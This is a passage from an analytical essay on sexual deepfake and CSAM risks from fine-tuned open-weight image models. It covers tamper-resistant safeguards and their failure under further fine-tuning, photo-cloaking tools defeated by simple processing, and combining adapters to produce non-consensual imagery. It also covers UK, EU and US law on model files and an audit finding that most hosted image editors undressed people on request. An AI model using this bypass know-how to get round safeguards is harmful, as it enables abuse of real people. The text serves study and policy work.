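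max over θ of [ min over φ in Φ of L_harm(φ(θ)) ]

while keeping performance on harmless pictures close to the original. Φ is the set of fine-tuning procedures that the developer rehearses, φ(θ) is the model after one of them, and L_harm is that model's error on the prohibited subject. The inner minimum represents the most successful attempt to teach the model, and the developer tries to make even that attempt fail. The result depends heavily on Φ, because the calculation doesn't cover any procedure left out of it.

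IMMA, an early method of this kind, made models hard to retrain on an unwanted subject. But Abdalla and colleagues found that it also degraded the harmless images the models generated and limited what they could learn afterwards. This is a serious drawback for open-weight models, which people choose largely because they can fine-tune them.

GIFT, Abdalla and colleagues' own method, alternates between ordinary training on safe pictures and steps that increase the model's error on the unwanted subject. It does this without simulating a particular attack. Raising the error alone could leave useful information in the model's inner layers, where later training might recover it. GIFT therefore also pushes the activity of those layers towards random noise whenever the model processes the unwanted subject.

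GIFT was tested on 26 objects, ten art styles and pornography. In the Van Gogh test, it blocked the style completely for about 600 training steps, compared with fewer than 100 for ESD. After that, the model began to copy its training pictures but still couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. In a single test with LoRA, an adapter trained on the ESD model recovered the erased concept, while one trained on the GIFT model did not. GIFT preserved harmless abilities better than IMMA, though it may still harm subjects that look similar to the unwanted one. The developer also has to supply representative examples of what it wants to block, and the tests covered only one concept at a time.

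Li, Pang and colleagues' method, Patronus, combines rehearsed fine-tuning with a filter that a user can't simply delete because it is part of the decoder. They retrained the decoder to produce a nearly blank picture when the compressed grid of numbers it receives represents sexual content. They then rehearsed fine-tuning on both the decoder and the diffusion network to make them harder to retrain.

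They also stated an attack budget, the amount of further training that a safeguard can withstand. Patronus held against anyone using fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 training steps. Beyond that it began to fail, and occasionally produced unsafe images. They calculate that an attack on Patronus needs ten times as much data and 25 times as much computing as an attack on existing defences. Patronus reduced image quality only slightly, scoring 23.6 against the unmodified model's 23.4 on a standard measure where lower is better. It also blocked about 1% of harmless requests.

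The 25-fold increase was from a very low starting point. Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuning ran for 5,000 steps in 16 minutes, so 500 steps at the same speed would take under two minutes. Steps in different set-ups aren't equivalent, but even if each one took ten times as long, t₁ would be about a quarter of an hour. The need for 2,000 pictures may be a bigger obstacle. It could matter for CSAM, which is a crime to possess, but it would hardly slow down someone training on adult pornography.

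Published budgets may also overstate the protection, because developers usually test a method against training similar to what they rehearsed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, retested IMMA and two other methods, CLAMP and MIMA, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the styles of well-known artists as the subject to be blocked, and measured protection as

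100 × (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

U₀ is how closely the unprotected model's pictures resemble the artist's work after fine-tuning, and U₁ is the same for the protected model. A score of zero means the safeguard made no difference, and a negative score means the protected model learned the style better. The table averages the scores across artists, or across groups of artists for MIMA.

| Method | Protection when later training matched the original studies | Protection in the test that weakened it most |
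|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 9.2 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | −5.3 |

A score of 20 is better than it may look, because two pictures in different styles still have a lot in common. When trained as expected, the protected models visibly failed to imitate the artists. But every change to that training reduced the average protection, and for IMMA and CLAMP it reduced the protection for each of the five artists. The changes required few resources, and people might make some of them without intending to defeat a safeguard. Preparing IMMA for two of the changes in advance did not restore the protection.

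They did not retest GIFT or Patronus, which may be sturdier. Both should get the same kind of independent test before a developer relies on them. The tests also used art styles as a stand-in for sexual content or a person's face, and the scores could differ for those.

Whether these safeguards survive ordinary LoRA training depends on what the adapter is trained to depict. Many erasure methods survive an adapter trained on harmless pictures. When the adapter is trained on the prohibited subject, plain erasure fails quickly, GIFT passed one reported test, and IMMA and CLAMP resist well only when the training stays close to what their developers expected. None of these studies shows a method working across the range of settings that hobbyists commonly use.

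Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. Li, Pang and colleagues agree, since a determined person could discard the protected weights and train from scratch. Hardly anyone could afford to train a base model, but published tests of tamper resistance involve far less training, with fine-tuning budgets of minutes or perhaps hours.

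These safeguards can help only with future releases, since older models stay in circulation without them. Hosts would also still need to check what people upload, and *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) studies how to screen finished adapters.

Modest resistance could still be worth having if it had almost no downside for users. It would stop some people who follow a tutorial and give up when the result is noise. But it would also give a developer a reason to describe a release as safe, and Li, Wang and colleagues warn that protection tested only under the expected conditions can create a false sense of security.

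### Protective changes to photographs

A person who fears that someone will train an adapter on her face has no control over the base model, but she may have some over the photographs. Several tools slightly alter a picture's pixels before its owner posts it, to try to disrupt any training that uses it. Anti-DreamBooth is meant for pictures of people, and Glaze is for artists who don't want a model to imitate their style.

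The objective resembles that of immunisation, but the tool changes the data instead of the weights. For a photograph x, the tool looks for a pattern δ that makes a model trained on x + δ perform as badly as possible, while keeping every pixel within a small distance of its original value. This limit keeps the photograph looking normal to friends, but it also leaves the person's face there for a model to learn from. Li, Wang and colleagues cite research on a related technique, which found that such changes can teach a model a misleading shortcut while leaving the underlying information in the picture intact.

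The protection has not proved durable in tests. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found that simple image processing with widely available software defeated Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and a third tool, Mist. Their study concerned artists' styles, not faces, but the reason for the failure applies to both. Whoever trains the model has the protected picture and can work on it for as long as they like.

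That person can also wait for better methods to be invented. A photograph protected today has to withstand those methods too, and its owner can't update copies that others have already saved. Developers of open-weight models face the same problem with their safeguards.

It is also difficult to protect enough of a person's pictures. Creţu and colleagues report that three to ten pictures are enough to personalise a model. Most people already have more unprotected photographs than that online, including some that friends, schools or employers posted. Someone could also take new ones in a public place. Protecting new pictures would make almost no difference for an actor or a politician with thousands of press photographs in circulation. It could help a private person with very few pictures online, provided that whoever collects them doesn't alter them first or use a newer method that needs only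 one photograph.

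## When a model file is itself unlawful

Neither safeguards in the weights nor protective changes to photographs remove finished adapters from circulation. Some legislators have therefore begun to outlaw making, supplying or keeping the file, even if nobody has used it yet. Such a law has to identify unlawful files before there is an image to judge, which is difficult because the same adapter can be put to harmless or abusive uses.

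### Four tests for condemning a file

A court or a hosting site might rule against a model file because of its training data, what it can produce, what its maker built or advertised it for, or how somebody used it. People who call a model illegal often don't distinguish between these grounds, but they require different evidence and can lead to different conclusions about the same file.

The training test depends on a fact that can't change later. If someone trained an adapter on CSAM, renaming the file or posting it without a description makes no difference. The moral case for the test is also strong, because the maker used pictures of real abuse. But the training pictures rarely come with the file, so it can be hard to prove what the maker used. The test can also be too broad. Because CSAM was found in LAION-5B, a rule that outlawed any model with even one such picture in its training data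 could outlaw Stable Diffusion 1.5. A workable rule needs either a threshold for the amount of CSAM or a requirement that the maker chose the material.

The capability test is closer to what people fear, since a file that can't produce abusive images does no harm of this kind. But many general image models could be unlawful under this test, at least after some fine-tuning. Applying the test can also lead someone to try to make the prohibited image, which may be a crime.

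The purpose test is the usual legal approach to things with both good and bad uses. A crowbar is legal, but carrying one to break into a house is not. Evidence of a model file's purpose might be its name, sample pictures, price or advertising, or messages between its maker and customers. The test protects people who make general tools, but it also favors makers who don't state a purpose. A page title like "Test model" gives no evidence of what an adapter is for, and the person who re-uploads a file may have a different purpose from the person who trained it.

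The use test is the least controversial, because it punishes someone for an abusive picture that they made or shared. Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence in England and Wales since 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force* and the law firm Kangs Solicitors. The creation offence applies only if the creator acted intentionally and did not reasonably believe the person had consented. But the use test does not make the model file itself unlawful, and it applies only after the harm, which usually happens on a private machine.

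### Direct harmful specialisation

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who study how to screen adapters for CSAM, chose a narrow form of the training test. For an adapter Δ and a prohibited category c, they define a label

y(Δ) = 1 if someone directly fine-tuned Δ on data from category c, and 0 otherwise

They call this property direct harmful specialisation rather than capability because an adapter has no capability of its own. Whether an adapter's specialisation counts as harmful depends on how people are expected to use the adapter and what a host will tolerate. For example, a host might allow adapters with some tendency towards adult content but none with any tendency towards sexual images of minors.

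Since an adapter generates nothing without a base model, a formula for its capability has to include more than the adapter:

h(θ, Δ, P)

where h is the share of pictures that fall in the prohibited category, θ is the base model, Δ is the adapter or set of adapters loaded with it, and P is the range of prompts that people use. Anyone who asks whether an adapter "can produce NCII" has to specify θ and P before the question has an answer. The label y(Δ) depends only on how the adapter was made.

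Two adapters that test as harmless separately can also produce harmful pictures when loaded together. Suppose 90% of a portrait adapter's pictures resemble a particular woman and none is sexual, while 90% of the pictures from an explicit adapter for the same base model are sexual and none resembles her. Testing each adapter separately gives h = 0 both times. If the two effects are independent, loading both adapters gives sexual pictures of her 81% of the time. Real adapters often interfere with each other, but even if the rate fell to 20%, a user would probably get such a picture within a few minutes.

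A host couldn't realistically test every pair. Pairing each of Wagner and Cetinic's 33,804 flagged adapters with just 1,000 explicit ones would give 33.8 million combinations. At one second each, testing them would take more than a year on a single machine and would still miss combinations of three.

Suriyakumar and colleagues deliberately leave out combined adapters, merged models and longer chains of changes. Their definition covers the part of the problem most directly tied to the uploaded file, which a host can check before other people download it. The definition works well for CSAM, because the training pictures are illegal wherever they came from, but badly for likeness adapters. Ordinary portraits of an actress are not a prohibited category, and even sexual pictures of adults don't show what the people in them consented to.

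The definition also has a loophole for merged models. If someone blends a CSAM adapter into an ordinary checkpoint, the new checkpoint has the same ability, although nobody has directly fine-tuned it on anything illegal. The definition is reasonable for a screening tool, but a criminal law that copied it word for word would be easy to evade.

### Hard cases

The table applies the four tests to six kinds of file, assuming that the makers used no illegal pictures for fine-tuning.

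| File | Training | Capability | Purpose | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled likeness adapter of an actress | Passes | Can produce NCII with an explicit base model or adapter | Unknown from the page | Decides the case |
| Satirical adapter of a head of state | Passes | The same as for the actress | Lawful mockery | Unlawful if someone makes realistic sexual images |
| Adapter of a consenting adult performer | Passes if she agreed to the training | Produces intimate images by design | Lawful within her consent | Unlawful beyond her consent |
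| Generic explicit adapter | Passes | Needs a real person's likeness from elsewhere | Sexual images of nobody in particular | Decides the case |
| Two lawful adapters combined | Both pass | Harmful only together | Lawful for each, unless someone packages them for abuse | The person who combines them is responsible |
| Capable base model | Passes, apart from possible traces in the original data | Broad, especially after fine-tuning | General | Decides the case |

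An adapter trained on images of an actress and one trained on images of a president may be technically identical, so only context can separate them. An empty page shouldn't count as evidence of innocence. If an outside index lists the actress's adapter with sexual sample pictures, a court or host has good reason to consider the index too. Considering context also protects a satirist, whose page might show the president riding a chicken. Both the actress and the president can still be victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and holding public office doesn't amount to consent.

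The performer's consent is the hardest to handle. She might agree to let one company make certain pictures for a year. A company that runs the adapter on its own servers can enforce those limits, but once it publishes the file, other people can use it to make pictures she refused, or keep using it after she has changed her mind. The file was lawful when it was made and hasn't changed since. A law based only on the file's original purpose would miss the later abuse, so consent to training should not count as consent to publishing the weights.

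Responsibility should usually start with the person who combines the two adapters to make NCII, since the adapters' makers may not know about each other's files. This changes if someone sells the adapters together or explains how to combine them to undress a named woman, because that person has supplied a tool for abuse even if each adapter is lawful alone.

### British law on CSAM generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies to the file itself. It makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating CSAM or helping to create it, and to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so an adapter can be covered whether or not it counts as a complete model. The wording about helping to create CSAM also suits a file that works only with a base model.

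The section mainly uses the purpose test. It does not require that the adapter was trained on CSAM or that a prosecutor produce an image made with it, though training data could be powerful evidence of the adapter's purpose. Merging a specialised adapter into a checkpoint would not easily avoid liability, since the law covers adapting a thing as well as making it.

Possessing the file is an offence even if the person never runs it. Someone who received it without asking has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A possessor or supplier also has a defence if they did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it. This second defence does not cover people who make or adapt such a file, presumably because they can be expected to know its purpose. The accused has to prove either defence. A collector who copies adapters in bulk may not have tried most of their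 10,000 files, but would find it hard to prove they had no cause to suspect one with an explicit file name.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the prohibited output includes some drawings and other non-photographic images as well as realistic ones. For Scotland, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* limits the definition to indecent photographs and images that pass for them. An adapter for cartoon images could therefore be covered in England but not in Scotland. Another provision extends the existing offence of possessing a paedophile manual to guidance on creating CSAM, which could include written instructions that come with a model file.

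Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, UK ministers decide when section 72 takes effect, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland decide when their own versions do. In late August 2026, the official text still marked all three provisions as not in force, and it is unclear whether any has taken effect since.

### British law on nudification tools

A nudification tool turns a picture of a clothed person into an apparent nude. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers these tools and others for making fake intimate images of adults. It came into force on 29 June 2026.

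| | CSAM generators (section 72) | Intimate image generators (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing | Offence | Not an offence |
| How a court decides what the file is for | Whether someone made or adapted it to create CSAM, or to help create it | Whether a reasonable person would think so in all the circumstances |
| Main defence | A possessor or supplier did not know, and had no cause to suspect | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent |
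| Maximum prison sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

A court can also fine an offender for either offence, and both laws apply to British nationals and companies that act abroad. In England and Wales, an offender sentenced to at least 12 months is also subject to the rules for registered sex offenders.

The possession gap is deliberate. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the ban is meant for the people and companies who design, supply and profit from the tools, not for individual users. There is also a practical reason for the distinction, since hardly anyone has a lawful reason to keep a CSAM generator, while a person may keep a generic explicit checkpoint to make pictures of invented adults. But someone can now lawfully keep both a likeness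 adapter and an explicit adapter, and commits an offence only when they create the image. If they merged the adapters into a new file for that purpose, they could already have made a prohibited tool.

Because the offences started on different dates, supplying an adapter for fake nudes of adults could be an offence in England under the new tool law in July 2026, but the equivalent offence for CSAM adapters was not yet in force. Prosecutors could still use older laws on the images themselves and on helping other people to commit crimes.

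Section 99 covers more than the word "nudification" suggests. Hanson and Levitt wrote that it applies to apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not people use them with consent. An adapter that a performer commissions of herself may therefore be a prohibited generator unless its maker can prove, as a defence, that they took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent. That should be fairly easy if the file stays on a machine the performer controls, but much harder if the maker posted it for anyone to download, because there may be no reasonable step left to take after that.

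The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026) describes this as a strict liability offence, meaning prosecutors need not prove a guilty state of mind. They must prove that the accused made or supplied the thing, and that a reasonable person would consider it to be for generating intimate images. The accused must then prove that they took reasonable steps. The government argues that the accused knows what precautions they took, and that making prosecutors prove a lack of precautions would greatly limit their ability to bring cases.

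This wording is hard to apply to the unlabelled adapter of an actress. An adapter made from red-carpet portraits is not obviously an intimate image generator, but a reasonable person might well decide that it is one if its uploader posts it in a group that trades sexual deepfakes. A generic explicit adapter poses the opposite problem, because it is openly sexual but need not depict an actual person. A capable base model with many ordinary uses should usually fall outside the wording, though a checkpoint advertised for "any celebrity" would not.

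The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published on 15 October 2026, gives the police guidance on the offence. It is non-statutory, so it can help officers decide which cases to pursue but can't change what the Act covers.

### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without consent, and the other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

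According to the regulation's recitals, which explain how its rules are meant to work, a provider (roughly, the person or company that develops a system and puts it on the market) can break either ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system intended to produce the prohibited material. The second is to offer a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards when producing such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A one-off image isn't enough to meet this second condition, because the outcome has to be reproducible.

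The recitals list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must take account of foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards "without significant technical modification". When people report that they have bypassed a safeguard, the provider should make reasonable corrections that take into account how it released the system, including as open source.

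That phrase comes without a definition of "significant", so it is unclear which changes count. Rewording a prompt doesn't modify the model. Switching off a separate filter may take only one changed setting, so a developer that relies on such a filter alone is in a weak position. Training a new adapter on a collected set of photographs looks much more like a significant modification. Loading somebody else's adapter is harder to classify, because it takes only a few clicks but changes the weights that generate the picture.

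If the phrase refers to the change in the model, a base model that needs an adapter to produce NCII probably falls outside the ban. If it refers to the user's effort, the developer might have to anticipate every popular adapter. The second reading would come close to banning capable open-weight image models, since no published safeguard reliably survives determined fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with the allowance for open-source releases and with the statement that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing technical capabilities. The first reading therefore seems more likely, though it would not exempt a base model that produces NCII as released.

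The rules on content are narrower than the British ones in some respects. They exclude cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a body, so the ban on intimate material would cover a realistic fake of a naked president but not a crude caricature. They also do not treat captioning or brightening an existing intimate picture as prohibited manipulation. The recitals call for distribution that lets the provider reliably collect and demonstrate a performer's consent. A hosted service can check consent for each person depicted, but someone who has downloaded an adapter can use it without asking anyone.

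### Adapters and hobbyists under the AI Act

The original AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. Its recitals add that a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. An adapter isn't even a complete model, so on an ordinary reading, a bare adapter file is not an AI system, and the new ban does not apply to someone who only uploads one.

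The answer changes when someone puts the adapter into a working product. A website that loads it with a base model and offers a button marked "undress" is an AI system with an obvious purpose. A downloadable package with the base model, the adapter and an interface probably is too. An authority might argue that an adapter's maker intends people to assemble such a system, but that would stretch the definition. British law avoids this problem by covering a "thing" that helps to create the image.

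An anonymous hobbyist may also fall outside the Act's definition of a provider. The Act covers free products as well as paid ones, but putting something on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who trains adapters in their spare time and gives them away may not be doing that, although they are much more likely to be if they take commissions or use free adapters to advertise a paid service. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not help here, because it does not apply to prohibited practices.

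Users are covered only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. This leaves out people who generate an image by accident or lawfully use a badly protected system. The 2024 Act also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity from its definition of a deployer, its word for a user. Someone at home who makes NCII of a colleague is therefore more likely to face national criminal law than the AI Act.

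The 2024 Act allows fines for a prohibited practice of up to €35 million or, for a business, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small and medium-sized businesses face the lower of the two limits, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July changes extended such caps to somewhat larger firms. These are maximums, and a small app developer would normally pay much less.

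According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office has exclusive supervision of a system when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The Office would therefore supervise a developer's own image service if its base model qualifies as general-purpose. National authorities would usually supervise a nudification app built on someone else's model, unless the app was part of a very large platform or search engine. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, so they don't cover the new bans. For now, the recitals are the main official explanation of the modification clause.

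### Federal and state law in the United States

American federal law deals mostly with images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act bans publishing intimate images without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, but it does not make it a crime to train, keep or post a likeness adapter. Its 48-hour removal duty also covers only images, not the files that generate them.

Federal CSAM law is broader. It covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child, altered images of an identifiable child, and obscene images of children, including drawings. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful regardless of the person's intention or whether the attempt succeeds. Yet none of this clearly makes it illegal to own an adapter made to produce such images.

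A prosecutor might argue that an adapter is itself a "visual depiction", which the statute defines to include stored data that can be converted into a visual image. A compressed photograph clearly fits that definition, but an adapter fits poorly because it needs a base model, a prompt and starting noise, and can yield any number of different pictures. The argument would be stronger for a badly trained adapter that reliably reproduced one of its training photographs. Someone who supplies an adapter could also be liable for aiding a particular person's crime, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the supplier intended to help.

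Some states have laws about the tools themselves. In 2025, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software or technology specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. Like section 72 in Britain, the law covers a person who keeps such a file but never runs it. It should not cover a general base model, which is not designed specifically for that purpose.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers unlawful sexual deepfakes as well as CSAM. Its test is narrower, however, because it prohibits developing or distributing an AI system only if the sole intent is to produce such material. The state attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. A maker could try to avoid liability by pointing to one ordinary use, such as portraits. As in Europe, it is also unclear whether an adapter on its own counts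 as an AI system. In 2025, California instead extended civil liability to people who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid, the making or sharing of sexual deepfakes. A tool's supplier could be liable, but only in connection with someone's abusive use of the tool.

Pressure for such laws has grown with the number of reports. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material, received 67,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and the figures don't show how many offenders used open-weight models.

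### Vagueness, expression and enforcement

Critics of tool laws can fairly ask what someone has to do to stay legal. Words such as "facilitating" could in theory cover a photo editor, a training program or a powerful graphics card, though the purpose requirement excludes most of these. Juries often apply a reasonable-person test in other areas of law, but the test gives a maker less certainty before uploading than a court has afterwards. This uncertainty is worst for people who make generic explicit adapters and for hobbyists who can't afford a lawyer. Published examples of which files are legal and which are not would help more than another general definition.

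Direct harmful specialisation is a clearer test, since it depends on whether the adapter's maker trained it on CSAM. A good rule would make adapters trained on CSAM always unlawful and apply a purpose test to all other files. Without the purpose test, the rule would miss most likeness adapters, as well as files that people merge or combine.

Freedom of expression is a more serious concern for images of adults than for CSAM. The European Union expressly considered it, and defended its bans as closely tailored because they cover only realistic material of identifiable people and permit material made with consent. The British memorandum on section 99 discusses fair trials and property but does not analyse freedom of expression. Section 99 has no defence for satire or art. The risk to satirists is limited in practice because the offence covers only tools for making intimate images, but an artist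 who builds a tool for realistic nude satire would have less protection.

In the United States, any broader federal law would have to satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on some virtual child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), partly because no real child was involved in making it. An adapter trained on real abuse images is much easier to distinguish from that case than one trained on lawful pictures. Courts might also treat publishing weights as speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code was speech and still upheld a ban on distributing a program for copying protected DVDs, because of what the program did. A law limited to a file's abusive function would have the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

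The hardest objection to answer is that these offences are difficult to enforce. Many makers are anonymous, some live in countries that won't cooperate, and a conviction doesn't delete the copies other people hold. An unlabelled adapter on a seized computer also looks much like any other 20 MB file, so police may not realise what they have found. How useful possession offences are therefore depends on how well such files can be identified.

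Busy accounts supplied most of the celebrity models on Civitai, so prosecuting a handful of the busiest could remove experienced makers and deter others, particularly those who take payments and can be traced through them. It would do little to stop a man who trains one adapter of someone he knows and never shares it. In England and Wales, training that adapter to make fake nudes is now a crime in itself, but the police will usually learn of it only if he shows somebody the pictures or they search his computer for another reason.

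## What hosting sites are required to do

Police usually learn about an adapter only after somebody has used it, but a hosting site has the file from the day it is uploaded. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) explains why sites still find such files hard to moderate. A model is partly like a post, because it can contain recoverable pieces of its training data, but it is also a tool that other people can use in ways its maker never planned. Platforms developed their rules for posts, which a moderator can view or read before deciding whether to remove them. A moderator who opens an adapter sees only numbers and has to judge how people will use it.

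In 2022, a researcher fine-tuned a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board, had it post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested keeping the file online with stronger warnings but disabling the features that let visitors run the model in a browser or deploy it with one click. Staff later blocked access altogether, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

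### Storing, recommending and running a model

Delangue's first suggestion separated storing a model from running it, and a host's responsibility should depend on which it does. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face stored over 2.9 million models in July 2026. Checking each one for five minutes would take one person about 134 years of full-time work. A host that only stores files can't reasonably know what all of them do. Its responsibility should start when it has a reason to look, such as a complaint, a journalist's list or an explicit file name.

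A host also recommends files when it decides which models appear first in search results and which tags visitors can browse. It can drop a file from both without deleting it, which makes casual users less likely to find it because they rarely look further than a search page. Bouchaud and Semenzin also found user-written posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the person's face. These posts contain no model but serve as buyer's guides, and a site can remove them under ordinary rules for text.

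A few sites have most of this influence. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that AI-generated sexual video online came disproportionately from a small number of models, and that a few sites, including Civitai, distributed most of the variants.

A hosting site has the most responsibility when it runs a model for visitors. Hugging Face's "Spaces" are free demos that work in a browser. In an image-editing Space, a visitor uploads a photograph, types an instruction and gets a new picture, without downloading anything or owning a graphics card. Because the model runs on the host's machines and not on a private one, the host can switch off a demo for everyone at once, much as the developer of a closed model can. The main difference is that someone other than the host wrote the demo, often using a third party's model.

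### What Hugging Face and Civitai prohibit

Hugging Face prohibits certain sexual content, while Civitai has banned real people as a subject.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | Allowed in general | No models or images of real people since May 2025 |
| Consent | Sexual content requires explicit consent | Plays no part in the ban as announced |
| Sexual content | Allowed, except without consent or for harassment | Allowed for fictional adults, with several categories banned since spring 2025 |
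| Minors | No underage nudity or sexual content involving minors | No sexual content involving minors |
| Main changes | No suitable policy in mid-2022; new terms on uploaders' duties by November 2025 | Ban on requests for real people in August 2024; ban on all real people in May 2025 |

Civitai's rule is easier to apply because a moderator only has to recognise a real person, not investigate consent. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* describes the rule as a welcome protection for the people depicted. But the rule also excludes satire and prevents people from sharing adapters of themselves.

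Hugging Face's rule protects more lawful uses but is less clear about adapters. It forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", but an adapter itself contains no sexual pictures. Transformer still treated all the adapters it reported in June 2026 as violations. That reading is sensible because their file names showed that the makers meant them for a checkpoint used mainly for pornography. None of the files had an age restriction. Naming likeness adapters in the policy would make the rule harder for uploaders to dispute, and the company could do so quickly. Under its *Terms of Service*, as they stood in April 2025, changes took effect ten days after posting.

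Both sites have had trouble moderating models as distinct from their sample pictures. Before its ban, Civitai removed sexual pictures of real people but kept the adapters that people used to make such pictures elsewhere. Benjamin Shultz told WIRED that dozens of models on Hugging Face still named real people in July 2026. Some had sample pictures that were suggestive but not nude, and he suspected that the uploaders had learned what might attract moderators.

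An uploader can choose tamer sample pictures, or post none, without changing the model's weights, so tame samples are poor evidence that a model is harmless. Explicit samples are still good evidence against it. A site can justify removing an adapter because a sample is an explicit picture of a named actress, but it shouldn't clear the adapter because the sample shows her in a coat.

Hugging Face also requires uploaders to reduce the risks of their models, including the risk that people will use them to make harmful content, according to Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action*. The company added this requirement to its terms after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned it that Australians were misusing some of the models it hosted to make child sexual exploitation material. Hugging Face has to act when reports or its own checks reveal a breach.

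This is a reasonable demand of a business, but a hobbyist may not know how to meet it. The makers Kang and colleagues interviewed were already unsure which responsibilities were theirs and how to verify that a model was safe. A short list of required steps would help them more than a general duty to reduce risk. For example, a host could ask whether the training pictures showed real people, whether those people agreed to publication, and which base models the maker had tested.

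The chipmaker Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. It promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and said it could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, but the announcement didn't mention content rules. Channelchek's *Nvidia Just Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever* reported that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators approved it.

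There is no sign so far that the agreement has changed policy or enforcement. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the site had removed a language model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones online, including others from the same uploader. The company didn't explain the difference. The year before, it had similarly removed some adapters of real people that journalists reported and left others.

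### The July 2026 audit of hosted demos

Bouchaud and Semenzin audited Hugging Face for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They tested demos that run on the site, so their results don't show how people use downloaded files. Visitors to these demos didn't need a likeness adapter because the photograph they uploaded supplied the face, so deleting every adapter of a real person from Hugging Face would not change the results.

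For the audit, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026, up to 100 in each. A language model then read the source code of those that produced images or video, looking for safeguards their authors had added. Only 3% checked the finished picture or video, and none checked the instructions or the uploaded photographs. According to a later US Senate letter, the researchers reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, so 3% would be about 15.

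The language model may have misread some of the code. A Space can also send its requests to an outside service whose filter wouldn't appear in the Space's code. But these problems would have to be very common to change the finding that most authors add no safeguards.

For the second part, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They prompted each model to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, using one plain instruction and no tricks to avoid a filter, and seven did so. WIRED noted that most of the tools were presented as general image editors. Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site, but these were the tools visitors were most likely to find.

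The third part recorded what people asked for. The researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which saved each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They didn't advertise the Spaces as sexual and kept no account details or IP addresses. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. To limit their exposure to the requests, they had an AI model sort them, then checked a sample by hand.

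The model classed about 790 of the requests (73%) as sexual. In 83% of those, the user wanted to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a child. Only 3.6% of requests involved somebody recognisable. The most popular adapters on Civitai depicted celebrities, so demos seem to put a different group of people at risk, although the researchers couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

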